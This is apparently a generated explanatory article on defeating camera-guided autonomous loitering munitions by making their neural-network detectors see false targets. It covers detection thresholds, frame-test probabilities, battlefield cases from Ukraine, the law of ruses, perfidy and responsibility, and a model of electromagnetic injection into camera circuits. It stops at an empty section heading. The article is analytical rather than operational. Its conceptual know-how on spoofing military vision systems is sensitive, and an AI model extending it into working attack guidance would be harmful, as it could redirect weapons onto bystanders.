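# Electronic attack that makes autonomous munitions detect false targets

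## How a munition finds its target with a camera

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can search or wait over an area before diving on a target. Usually a person watches its video over a radio link and tells it what to hit, so the usual defence is to jam that link. Some munitions now carry a camera and a small computer running a neural network, and can finish the attack with the link cut. One proposed defence against these is to disturb the camera electronically so that the network detects targets that are not there, in the hope that the munition dives on one of them.

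The proposal works only if the defender's signal alters the camera's image, the altered image produces a false target, and the false target then passes whatever checks the munition applies. All of this has to happen from a useful distance, possibly against many munitions at once. How hard each step is depends on how the munition converts light into steering commands and how much of the target selection a person did beforehand.

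### Who chooses the target

Terminal guidance steers a munition during the last part of its flight, as it closes on its target. It can use a camera in two modes.

In the operator-selected mode, a person watches the video, marks an object and hands control to software, which keeps the munition aimed at that object. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, describes this mode under its common name, machine vision: the drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. ISW added that these drones could not tell targets apart by themselves.

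In the software-selected mode, the software chooses the target instead of a person marking one. Before launch, an operator loads a route or search area and a neural network trained to recognize certain kinds of object. The software attacks when an object of one of those kinds appears in the camera image.

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), by Ukrainian investigators at the Molfar Intelligence Institute, explains three terms used in the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system may find and follow objects, but an operator orders the attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while an operator watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system attacks by itself and nobody can step in. These terms describe the degree of human supervision, whereas the two modes differ only in whether the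 network's output can become the aim point before a person has looked at it. A drone that proposes targets and waits for an operator's click is therefore operator-selected, however sophisticated its software.

The same drone can offer both modes. The Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that going from "software proposes, operator confirms" to full autonomy takes no new hardware or software, only a decision to drop the confirmation. It also argues that Russia would want to do this because hitting a moving target deep behind the front by remote control takes a satellite network like Starlink or a long chain of relays. Without those, a long-range drone can attack only places whose coordinates were known in advance, unless it can search for targets itself.

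### From lens to steering command

For each frame of video, light from the ground passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure. During readout, circuits on the chip turn each charge into a small voltage, amplify it and convert it into a number. Most cheap sensors read out their cells one row at a time, so the bottom of the picture shows a slightly later moment than the top.

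The numbers then cross a data link to the image signal processor. This link is a cable or a few circuit-board tracks inside the airframe, often only centimetres long, and is separate from the radio link to the operator. The sensor's wiring and this data link are where radio interference can get into the picture. Each cell on a colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the image signal processor has to estimate the other two from neighbouring cells. It also corrects brightness and colour balance and smooths out noise.

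Software usually shrinks the finished picture to the input size of the object detector, a neural network that marks objects with boxes, class labels and confidence scores. The detector processes each frame separately, so software called a tracker links detections of the same object across frames. A typical tracker predicts where each known object should appear next, looks for a detection near that spot, and updates its estimate. Many trackers start a new track only after the detector has found an object in several frames, and keep an existing track through a few frames in which the detector misses the object.

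The last step is steering. If the tracked box is to the right of the picture's centre, the target is to the right of where the camera points, and the distance in pixels corresponds to an angle. The autopilot turns to reduce that angle or, in better systems, to intercept the target where it is heading. The process repeats when the next frame arrives a few hundredths of a second later.

Military writers call the middle of this chain automatic target recognition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, divides it into detecting, classifying and tracking in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

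Some systems in which an operator selects the target don't use a detector. In this method, called pixel lock, the software saves a small patch of the image around the point the operator marked, then searches nearby in each new frame for the patch that resembles it most. The software doesn't classify objects, so an electronic attack can't make it report a false tank, though it might make it lose track of the patch.

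A munition may also use its camera earlier in the flight to find its own position. Software compares the ground below with stored images tied to coordinates. The Molfar Intelligence Institute notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, and that the Russian Kh-101 missile uses it with a unit of about 20 kilograms built around a 25-megahertz processor. A computer the size of a credit card now does the same work. This method determines only the munition's position, so it can't detect false targets. News reports often describe any drone that flies by camera as "AI-guided", even if it uses the camera only to navigate.

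### Boxes, scores and thresholds

For each object it reports, a detector produces a box (four numbers that give its position and size), a class label such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Кузаков and Мартищенко on Ukrainian forces, quotes a drone user who says the AI picks up a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all, and marks it on the screen with a little square.

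The small squares that mark detected objects are the boxes left after filtering. A common network design scores thousands of candidate boxes in every frame, most of them over empty ground. The software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which the designers set. Several of the remaining boxes often cover the same object, so the software then compares them in pairs. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and if that ratio is high, it keeps only the box with the better score.

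Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a frame contains a truck that scores 0.83 and a shed whose best "truck" score is 0.31. The system correctly reports one truck. If a disturbance raises the shed's score to 0.55, the system also reports the shed as a truck, which is a false detection. A disturbance that lowers the real truck's score to 0.45 causes a missed detection. The score is learned in training and may not match the probability that the detection is correct. Detections that score 0.9 can be wrong far more than one time in ten, especially in images unlike the training images.

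Engineers measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real:

precision = true detections / (true detections + false detections)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports:

recall = true detections / (true detections + missed detections)

A detector that finds 80 of 100 trucks and also reports 20 trucks that do not exist has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.8. Raising the threshold, the score required to report a target, generally increases precision but lowers recall. A designer worried about false targets can therefore always raise the threshold, but the munitions will then fly past more real ones.

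Similar errors happen without interference. ISW describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, one of the first munitions in the war with an automatic lock-on mode, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The video cannot show whether the detector, the tracker or something else failed.

### Why jamming stops short

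Electronic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy, from radio to light, to disrupt, deceive or damage an opponent's equipment. Against drones, it has mostly meant jamming and spoofing. Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise, so that the drone no longer receives commands or the operator no longer receives video. Jamming also works on the faint signals of navigation satellites. Spoofing sends counterfeit satellite signals that give the drone a wrong position.

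Jamming a command link and jamming satellite navigation both attack a receiver. A munition that has already locked onto its target and steers by its own camera needs only light from outside, and the frames travel from sensor to processor over a few centimetres of wire. A jammer aimed at the command link, however strong, has no command to block. Jamming satellite navigation similarly fails if the munition finds its route by matching the ground against stored images. The Molfar Intelligence Institute adds that onboard guidance keeps working when hills and buildings cut the radio link, as they often do in the last moments of a dive.

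CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including the last-mile approach, raised the share of drones reaching their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from manufacturers and may not be accurate. They are also somewhat inflated because Ukrainian forces counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" as success.

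Jamming still has an effect, because it removes the human operator. On 2 December 2026 Russian drones struck scattered points in central Kyiv. *Куда попало* ("Anywhere at all") (Ханас, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, attributed the scatter to the two domes of electronic warfare over the city, which left the drones flying on automatic guidance. The Ukrainian article *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* summarises a Financial Times story in which Beskrestnov said that a jammed drone on the standard program keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a drone on another program strikes anywhere. If Beskrestnov is right, jamming can switch a munition from the operator-selected mode to the software-selected one in mid-flight over a city.

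### How far away recognition works

According to a CSIS study, better software had extended the distance at which Ukrainian drones could recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit included in the study, has a computer and camera that fit in a module the size of a bar of soap. It locks onto vehicles and people from 1 kilometre and can engage targets moving at up to 64 kilometres per hour.

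According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and had trouble following moving targets. The manufacturer also said that the cameras on first-person-view drones (small quadcopters that a pilot flies through video goggles) could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

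Both accounts may be true, because range depends on optics as much as on the network. In a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree view, a seven-metre vehicle is about 26 pixels wide at 300 metres, 8 at 1 kilometre and 4 at 2 kilometres. Those numbers halve if the software shrinks the image by half before passing it to the detector. Few detectors do well on 4 pixels, so reaching 2 kilometres takes a narrower lens or a finer sensor as well as better training. Cheap drones tend to have neither the lens nor the sensor. The CSIS averages also come largely from people who make or buy these systems, so the averages probably describe the better ones.

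### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. On 24 August The New York Times reported, citing Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage, that the drone had itself chosen its final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

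Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigation in detail. The drones in this series of attacks carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers for robotics and machine vision that cost a few hundred dollars. The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and read code showing what kinds of object the software would recognise and attack. They believe operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and the software then picked out a target there, probably the propane tanks.

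The missing antenna is weak evidence. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (DroneXL, 2026) points out that a drone can fly to stored coordinates on a decades-old kind of autopilot. The Jetson is also inconclusive, because a drone can use one to match terrain images, as an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, did. The DroneXL article overlooks this use when it argues that a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need a Jetson. The code is the strongest evidence, since software that only navigates does not need a list of things to attack. But outsiders cannot check the code, and the Ukrainian officials who described it have a side in the war. Reporters photographed modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from pictures that the hardware was its own, but the Times article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

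The drone also missed its target. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Based on the available reports, it may have selected its target as intended but failed to fly to it.

A defender can also learn from a readable module what the detector looks for, which is the first thing anyone creating a false target would want to know. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that intact test drones also carried unencrypted modules with the targeted object classes in the code. The press accounts mention only the classes, not the network's weights or its threshold, which would be more useful. Defenders can't count on finding readable modules, however. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks.

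### What armies field in late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and that talk of an imminent revolution was premature. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had also found no real autonomy on the battlefield. In 2024 Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

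Even then, ISW's own paper describes an exception, a Russian drone with a Jetson module that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets with no operator approving the strike. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. The judgement that full autonomy had not arrived was therefore about scale and reliability, since Russia was reportedly already testing it in combat.

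Since then the trials have moved to cheaper and more numerous aircraft. According to DroneXL, Russia tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months, limiting some flights to targets a person had picked, and began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026. The Molniya is mass-produced, so a working AI-guided version could spread quickly. Meduza, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, reports that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea.

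| System | What the camera software reportedly does | Mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Locks onto a target; faults in 2023 and 2024 | Operator-selected | ISW |
| ZIR kit (Ukraine) | Detects vehicles and people, then holds the lock without a link | Operator-selected, with full autonomy as the maker's goal | CSIS |
| V2U (Russia) | Matches terrain; homes on targets | Both, in tests | DroneXL |
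| Molniya with Jetson module (Russia) | Matches terrain; picks an object of a trained class | Software-selected, in combat tests | Meduza |
| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile (Russia) | Unknown; Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson module inside | Unknown | The Insider |

The operator-selected mode is still the most common. Meduza writes that, as of August 2026, militaries had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. In late October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both armies use AI-powered drones and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expected AI might lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

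The December attacks on Kyiv may mark a further step. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports analyst Ivan Luzghin's estimate that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia chose daylight to calibrate optical terminal guidance on a real city and to check the results in videos that residents post. It is unclear how many of the drones carried a detector. The Molfar Intelligence Institute has traced a camera-navigation module called Susanin to the Geran-4 and Geran-5, two of Russia's long-range attack drones. A drone with only that module could cross a jammed city by matching the ground below it, without searching for a target.

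## When a false detection protects the defender

A munition that searches for targets, unlike a drone that uses its camera only to navigate, can dive on something that isn't there and miss what it would otherwise have hit. A false detection also protects the defender if it makes the munition break off or run out of time, but many false detections have none of these effects.

### Deceiving, hiding, blinding and destroying

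A defender who interferes with a camera-guided munition can have four aims. Deceiving the munition means causing a false detection, and hiding a target means causing a missed one. Blinding the munition means making its picture unusable to the software, and destroying it means damaging the electronics so that it can't steer or fly.

A loitering munition carries one warhead and dives once, so a false detection needs to succeed only once to use it up. A hidden truck has to stay hidden for as long as it is in view, and a munition that fails to detect it flies on, still armed, perhaps towards another truck.

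Blinding lasts only while the signal reaches the camera. A blinded munition might hold its last heading, climb and look again, or destroy itself, depending on its program. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, uses the term "random drop" for a strategy in which the defender wants errors but doesn't choose which ones. Its familiar example is smoke, which makes a guided weapon less accurate. The weapon may still hit its target, or it may land in a field or a populated area. Random drop is easier than causing a particular error, and it may be enough, since an army that loses faith in a weapon may withdraw it.

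Destroying the electronics works regardless of the munition's software, so it also stops munitions that use pixel lock or only match terrain. However, it generally requires a much stronger signal than disturbing an image, and the disabled munition still crashes somewhere while armed.

There is little evidence about deceiving military systems. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, considered both hiding and deception but tested only hiding. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies, because they take a lot of knowledge about the system and cheaper methods often work better. That conclusion doesn't apply to false detections, which the study left for later work.

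*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, October 2026) argues that armies should aim deception at the enemy's automated classifiers as well as at commanders. Maurin, a former member of a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. But he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed fakes to recognise them, so a given deception may work only until the enemy has studied it.

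### What the munition does next

The effect of a false detection depends on the guidance mode and on the stage of the flight.

| Mode and stage | What a false detection can cause |
|---|---|
| Software-selected, flying to the search area | No effect, if the software ignores detections until the munition arrives |
| Software-selected, searching | A wasted dive, a detour to look more closely, or an aborted attack if the software reports false civilians |
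| Software-selected, diving | A track pulled off its target, or no effect if the false box is far from the track |
| Operator-selected, before the lock | Lost time while the operator looks at the box, or a wasted dive if the operator approves it |
| Operator-selected, after the lock, with a detector | A track pulled off its target, or no effect |
| Operator-selected, after the lock, with pixel lock | No effect, because no detector is running |

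The defender hopes the munition will waste its dive on a false target, which requires no human mistake in the software-selected mode. But the software might send the munition closer for a better look before committing to the dive. If the disturbance has stopped by then, the false target disappears and the munition has lost only some time and fuel, which matters most when it is near the end of its endurance.

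To make a munition abort its attack, a defender needs a different kind of false detection. Kwik imagines a weapon that holds fire when it counts too many civilians around its target, and a defender who makes it detect dozens who aren't there. This would work only on a munition that checks for civilians. The press reports on the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia mention only kinds of object to attack, and software that looks only for those would presumably ignore false civilians.

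Making a munition miss by pulling its tracker off the target is hard, because the false box has to keep moving away from the target during the dive without jumping so far that the tracker rejects it. A tracker may accept a false box 20 pixels from the object's predicted position and ignore one on the far side of the picture. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, 20 pixels correspond to about 5 metres on the ground at a range of 300 metres, but to less than 1 metre at 50 metres. If the false box stays the same number of pixels away, the munition still ends up almost on the target.

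In the operator-selected mode, a false target has to convince the operator, who can ignore a box labelled "tank" if it contains only an empty field. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and reported that makers advertise most existing types as requiring an operator to authorise each strike. The operator can also call off an attack if conditions change.

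Many such boxes are still a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues expected false positives to occupy reviewers until they had to ignore the AI altogether. A munition operator who ignores the boxes has to search by eye, at distances where a pilot may see nothing.

If a munition can choose its own targets once its radio link is jammed, jamming makes deception more likely to succeed, because no operator can reject the false target. Jamming also prevents an operator from calling off the attack if the munition dives on bystanders.

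### How often a false target passes a frame test

Suppose a munition commits to a dive only when its detector reports a target in at least three of five consecutive frames, and that interference causes a false detection in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. All the numbers in this example are invented.

There are ten ways to choose three frames out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. A window of five frames therefore passes with probability

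P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.1, this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. With p = 0.3, it is about 16%. Tripling the single-frame error rate makes a window about 19 times as likely to pass, because at least three errors have to fall in the same window.

A munition that searches for a while has many chances to go wrong. At 30 frames per second, 20 seconds of video contain 120 separate windows. The probability that at least one of them passes is

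1 − (1 − P)¹²⁰

which is about 64% when p = 0.1. For an undisturbed detector that makes a false detection in one frame per hundred, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. The test therefore copes well with occasional errors and badly with steady interference. Software that also checked overlapping windows would commit to a false target more often still, roughly 90% of the time at p = 0.1.

So far the false boxes could appear anywhere in the picture. A stricter test requires them to appear in the same place. Suppose the picture is divided into 100 equal regions and each disturbed frame contains one false box, which is equally likely to fall in any region. Two further boxes must match the first, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The chance that false boxes pass the test in at least one of 120 windows falls from 64% to about 0.01%. Even at p = 0.3, it is about 0.3%.

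If the interference puts the box in the same region every time, its chance stays at 64%. Against this test, a defender gains much more by keeping the box in the same region than by raising the error rate.

The assumption that frames are independent is also doubtful. Successive frames show nearly the same scene through the same circuits, so errors probably come in bursts. Suppose the average is still one false detection in ten frames, but the interference affects only one window in five and causes false detections in half of that window's frames. An affected window then passes half the time, so 10% of all windows pass instead of 0.9%. Over 120 windows, a false commitment is almost certain.

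Correlation over a whole flight has the opposite effect. Suppose one munition in five is susceptible throughout its flight, perhaps because of how its wires run, and the other four never respond. The average across all the munitions is still one false detection in ten frames. Nearly every susceptible munition commits to a false target, so about 20% of all the munitions do, instead of 64%. Transmitting for longer wouldn't help against the rest.

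| Invented case | One window passes | At least one of 120 passes |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, any place | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| p = 0.1, any place | 0.9% | 64% |
| p = 0.3, any place | 16% | Almost 100% |
| p = 0.1, boxes must match among 100 regions | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| p = 0.3, boxes must match among 100 regions | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| Average 0.1, errors in bursts | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Average 0.1, one munition in five susceptible | 10% | 20% |

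An error rate per frame, which a laboratory test might report, is therefore not enough to predict how many munitions would turn aside. A defender would also need to know whether the boxes stay in place and how the errors cluster across frames and cameras.

A real target passes the same test much more easily. If the detector finds a truck in 80% of frames, 94% of windows pass. Interference with p = 0.1 is unlikely to make the munition choose a false target over a truck already in view, so the false target usually has to appear before the truck does.

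### Where the munition goes instead

A munition that dives at a false detection can still hit people, because the false box usually covers a piece of ground where people may be standing. This weakens the case for causing false detections, which assumes that a munition aimed at nothing is safer than one aimed at something. Kwik describes a weapon that mistakes handbags for rifles near a busy market because its opponent caused the error to draw fire away from soldiers. A defender can't keep the dive away from people without controlling where the false box appears.

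Kwik also gives a parallel from the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect the real targets and didn't want the houses destroyed.

A false detection can also cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose 100 munitions of the kind Beskrestnov described search a district until their fuel runs out. Without interference, 40 would find a real target and 60 would find nothing. Now suppose interference makes 64% of each group commit to a false target first.

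The defender prevents attacks on about 26 of the 40 real targets, but also causes about 38 munitions to dive that would have found nothing. In total, about 64 munitions dive at places nobody chose. If one in ten of those dives lands among bystanders, about six do. Not all of this harm is additional, because a munition that runs out of fuel also falls somewhere, possibly with a live warhead. The exchange may be good for the defender over farmland, but it could easily be bad over a city.

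### Ruses and perfidy

International law allows armies to trick each other. The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), a 1977 treaty whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which are acts intended to mislead an enemy or induce him to act recklessly. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse must not break any other rule of the law of armed conflict or exploit the enemy's trust in legal protection.

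The ICRC's explanation of the term adds smoke and feints. An expert manual on air and missile warfare, which Kwik cites, is even closer to this case because its examples include false electronic and optical means of deceiving the enemy. A false tank in a munition's camera image seems to fit the definition well.

Article 37 also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. The Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse* explains that perfidy exploits confidence in legal protection, whereas a ruse exploits ordinary tactical confidence. A false military target invites an attack, so it doesn't exploit confidence in legal protection.

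False civilians or false ambulances are a harder case. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read Article 37 as referring to a human enemy, reasoning that a machine only executes its program and can't be fooled. He and two co-authors took a broader view in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They argued that if software withholds fire because it has classified something as protected, it has relied on the signal in the way that matters for perfidy.

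Their main argument is that, on the narrow reading, the weapons that check most carefully for protected status would be the easiest to exploit, which would give armies a reason to remove the checks. They also cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol for the view that the ban preserves the reliability of legal signals, which matters just as much when software reads them.

Even on this broader view, perfidy requires the deceiver to exploit the restraint and cause human harm. A defender who makes a munition detect false civilians would fall outside the definition if he merely survives, but could fall within it if he uses the pause to kill enemy soldiers. Kwik also considered whether false civilians count as human shields. His first instinct was that they don't, because no real civilian is in danger, but he saw reasonable arguments for either position.

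### Who is responsible for the dive

A lawful ruse can still carry duties towards civilians, and the strictest duties fall on whoever carries out an attack. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel one if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. These duties also apply in defence, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".

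On the traditional view, the army that launched the munition is the attacker wherever the munition lands, just as it would be if enemy misdirection made a bomb miss. William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Kwik discusses, calls this kind of defence a parry. The defender redirects the violence away from the intended target without choosing a new one, so the defender doesn't become the attacker.

The Oslo Manual, a set of rules drawn up by legal experts, transfers responsibility to a person who takes control of an enemy weapon. Dinstein and Dahl (2020), in *Unmanned Maritime Systems*, the manual's section on naval drones, tie that responsibility to the degree and duration of control. For partial interference, Kwik reports, the manual distinguishes three cases:

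- If the defender knowingly directs the weapon at a target or type of target of the defender's choice, responsibility shifts to the defender.
- If the defender intends the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately, responsibility also shifts.
- If the defender only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the duties of an attacker appear to stay with the army that launched it.

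Kwik would also shift responsibility in the third case. If a defender makes a weapon detect false tanks where civilians are present, some of the shots will foreseeably hit civilians. The defender should then take the precautions that Article 57 requires of any attacker.

Part of his reasoning is that the weapon's owner often can't discover the deception in advance. He was writing about deceptive patterns and corrupted training data, and the point is weaker for electronic interference, which every modern army expects. It still applies to some extent, because a defender who disturbs cameras over a city probably knows more about who lives there than the people who launched the munitions.

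Even a defender who isn't an attacker must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, under Article 57. Article 58 requires each side to move civilians away from military objectives where feasible, and to avoid placing such objectives in densely populated areas. Interference equipment would normally be a military objective itself, so Article 58 affects where a defender can put it. According to Kwik, a defender also may not use a deception that will obviously send a weapon on a rampage through a crowded street. But only an attacker has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

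Under Article 51, the army that launched the munition keeps its obligations to civilians even if the defender violates its own. Kwik adds that launching badly compromised systems could itself amount to an indiscriminate attack. Bode and Watts want states to go further and keep populated areas free of loitering munitions that select their own targets.

### The reply that an undisturbed munition also kills

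A defender can object that the munition was going to attack anyway. As far as anyone has reported, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was working without interference. If interference had diverted it into an empty car park, the three would have lived.

The strength of this reply depends on what the munition would have hit. When the target stands among homes, as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did, most diversions would be no worse than the intended strike. When the target is an armoured vehicle at the edge of a village, an undisturbed munition would probably kill soldiers, whom an enemy may lawfully attack, while a diverted one might kill villagers. When the munition would have found no target, the reply fails because there was no attack to prevent.

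If the law treats the defender as the attacker, the Protocol's test compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage rather than simply counting lives. Its text doesn't mention civilians whom the diversion saves. A defender would surely want them to count, which seems fair in a city under attack.

Defenders will rarely know what a particular munition was about to hit, but they are more likely to know where people are. Kwik suggests several precautions for a deceiver who becomes an attacker, including triggering the effect only when few civilians are nearby. Defenders of a town would then have to disturb the munitions while they are still over open country, which is possible only if the interference reaches that far and the munitions are already searching for targets there.

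## How radio interference alters a camera's picture

Radio waves can change a camera's picture only by getting in through the wiring behind the sensor's cells. They can't do it through the lens, because the cells respond to light.

Every wire and copper track in a circuit acts as an unintended antenna and picks up some of the radio energy around it, an effect engineers call coupling. Electromagnetic injection uses coupling to add false voltages to a device's circuits by transmitting radio interference.

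### The injection model

*SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 80 studies of electromagnetic injection into one model. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a review. Research on such attacks began in the 1960s with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions. By the late 1990s, researchers were studying powerful transmitters that could disrupt or destroy civilian equipment. Many newer studies use much weaker signals, which leave the device working but falsify its measurements.

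The model centres on the sampler, a circuit that measures a voltage at regular moments and turns each measurement into a number. A camera has samplers that measure the pixels, and the chip that receives the picture has others that read the pulses on the data link. For the nth measurement,

Samp[n] = S[V(t), C(t), R(t)]

Samp[n] is the resulting number, t is the time of the measurement, and S is the conversion. V(t) is the voltage the sampler measures, C(t) is the clock, a regular pulse that sets when it measures, and R(t) is the reference voltage it compares with V(t). Interference on any of these three inputs can make the number wrong. A disturbed clock makes the sampler measure at the wrong moment, and a drop in the reference voltage makes every reading too high.

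Most attacks on sensors add a voltage to the input:

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

V_true(t) is the voltage without interference, and V_adv(t) is the signal the attacker transmits. T is the transfer function, which covers everything that happens to the signal on its way into the circuit. It depends on the distance and angle between transmitter and target, the casing material, and how strongly the wires respond to the signal's frequency. The attacker chooses V_adv but does not control T, which changes whenever the camera moves or turns.

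Jiang and colleagues also write out the conversion in full:

Samp[n] = round((2^N − 1) × clip(V / R))

V and R are the two voltages at the instant of measurement, and N is the number of bits in the result. "Clip" replaces any ratio below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, and "round" gives the nearest whole number. With eight bits, 2^N − 1 is 255, so a pixel's brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white.

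Suppose the sampler's reference is 1 volt, a dark pixel produces 0.4 volts and a bright one 0.8 volts (all invented figures). Without interference, their values are 102 and 204. If interference adds 0.4 volts to each, the dark pixel rises by 102 to 204, but the bright one rises by only 51 because the sampler's maximum output is 255. If the interference subtracts 0.4 volts instead, the values fall to 0 and 102.

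The same equation describes a digital line when N = 1. The reading is 0 if the voltage is below half the reference and 1 if it is above. Suppose the line carries 0.2 volts to signal a zero. Interference that adds 0.2 volts leaves the reading at 0, but interference that adds 0.4 volts changes it to 1. Weak interference therefore alters an analogue picture slightly, but interference alters a digital picture only when it is strong enough to flip bits.

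A wrong number matters only if the device acts on it, so the model has a second step:

State[n] = P[State[n − 1], Samp[n]]

State[n] is the device's condition after the nth measurement, and P is the rule that produces it from the previous condition. In a munition, P would include the detector, the tracker and the autopilot, and the state would include whatever target the software is following. Each pixel is one of roughly a million samples in a frame, so most isolated errors would not change the state.

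### Disrupting and controlling attacks

In a disrupting attack, the attacker corrupts data without choosing the result. In the model, State[n] only has to differ from State_true, the state the device would otherwise have reached. A controlling attack has to produce State_target, a state the attacker chose. For example, causing any false detection is disruption, but making the detector report a tank in a particular empty field requires control.

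Disruption can work as a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the target's internal workings and needs little more than its approximate operating frequency. A controlling attack is white-box. According to Jiang and colleagues, the attacker must know exactly when the sampler measures and needs a similar device to practise on. An army that has recovered intact drones, as Ukraine has, can get a practice device more easily than it can learn the timing.

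Timing matters because a camera transmits its pixels in a fixed order, so each pixel's place in the picture corresponds to a moment in the readout. A sensor with 1,280 columns and 960 rows that sends 30 frames per second without pauses takes about 35 millionths of a second to send each row and about 27 billionths to send each pixel. If a signal meant for the top of the picture starts a hundredth of a second late, it appears 288 rows too low.

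The review distinguishes three degrees of timing. Simple disruption requires no particular timing. With relative timing, the false samples must be correctly spaced but can start at any moment, so the attacker can draw a shape without choosing where it appears. With absolute timing, the attacker also chooses the starting moment, which determines the shape's position.

Even relative timing has to be accurate to keep the shape still. If the attacker's estimate of the frame rate is off by 1 percent, the shape slides by about 10 rows per frame and crosses the picture in a little over three seconds. A drift that slow might pass a test over five consecutive frames, since real objects also move across the image, but a shape that jumps to a random place in every frame probably wouldn't.

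Researchers have found two ways to get absolute timing. They can pick up the device's own faint radio emissions, which usually requires being very close to it, or send it something that makes it start a new cycle, as one team did with keyboards. Jiang and colleagues found that precise synchronisation was relatively rare in the literature.

Signal strength poses a similar problem. More power will usually change a reading, but setting the reading to a particular value requires the added voltage to fall within narrow limits. In almost all the attacks in the review that controlled a reading, the researchers could watch the sampler's output while they adjusted the signal. A defender on the ground cannot see the munition's picture and would have to guess the right strength.

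### Two entry points and two kinds of sensor

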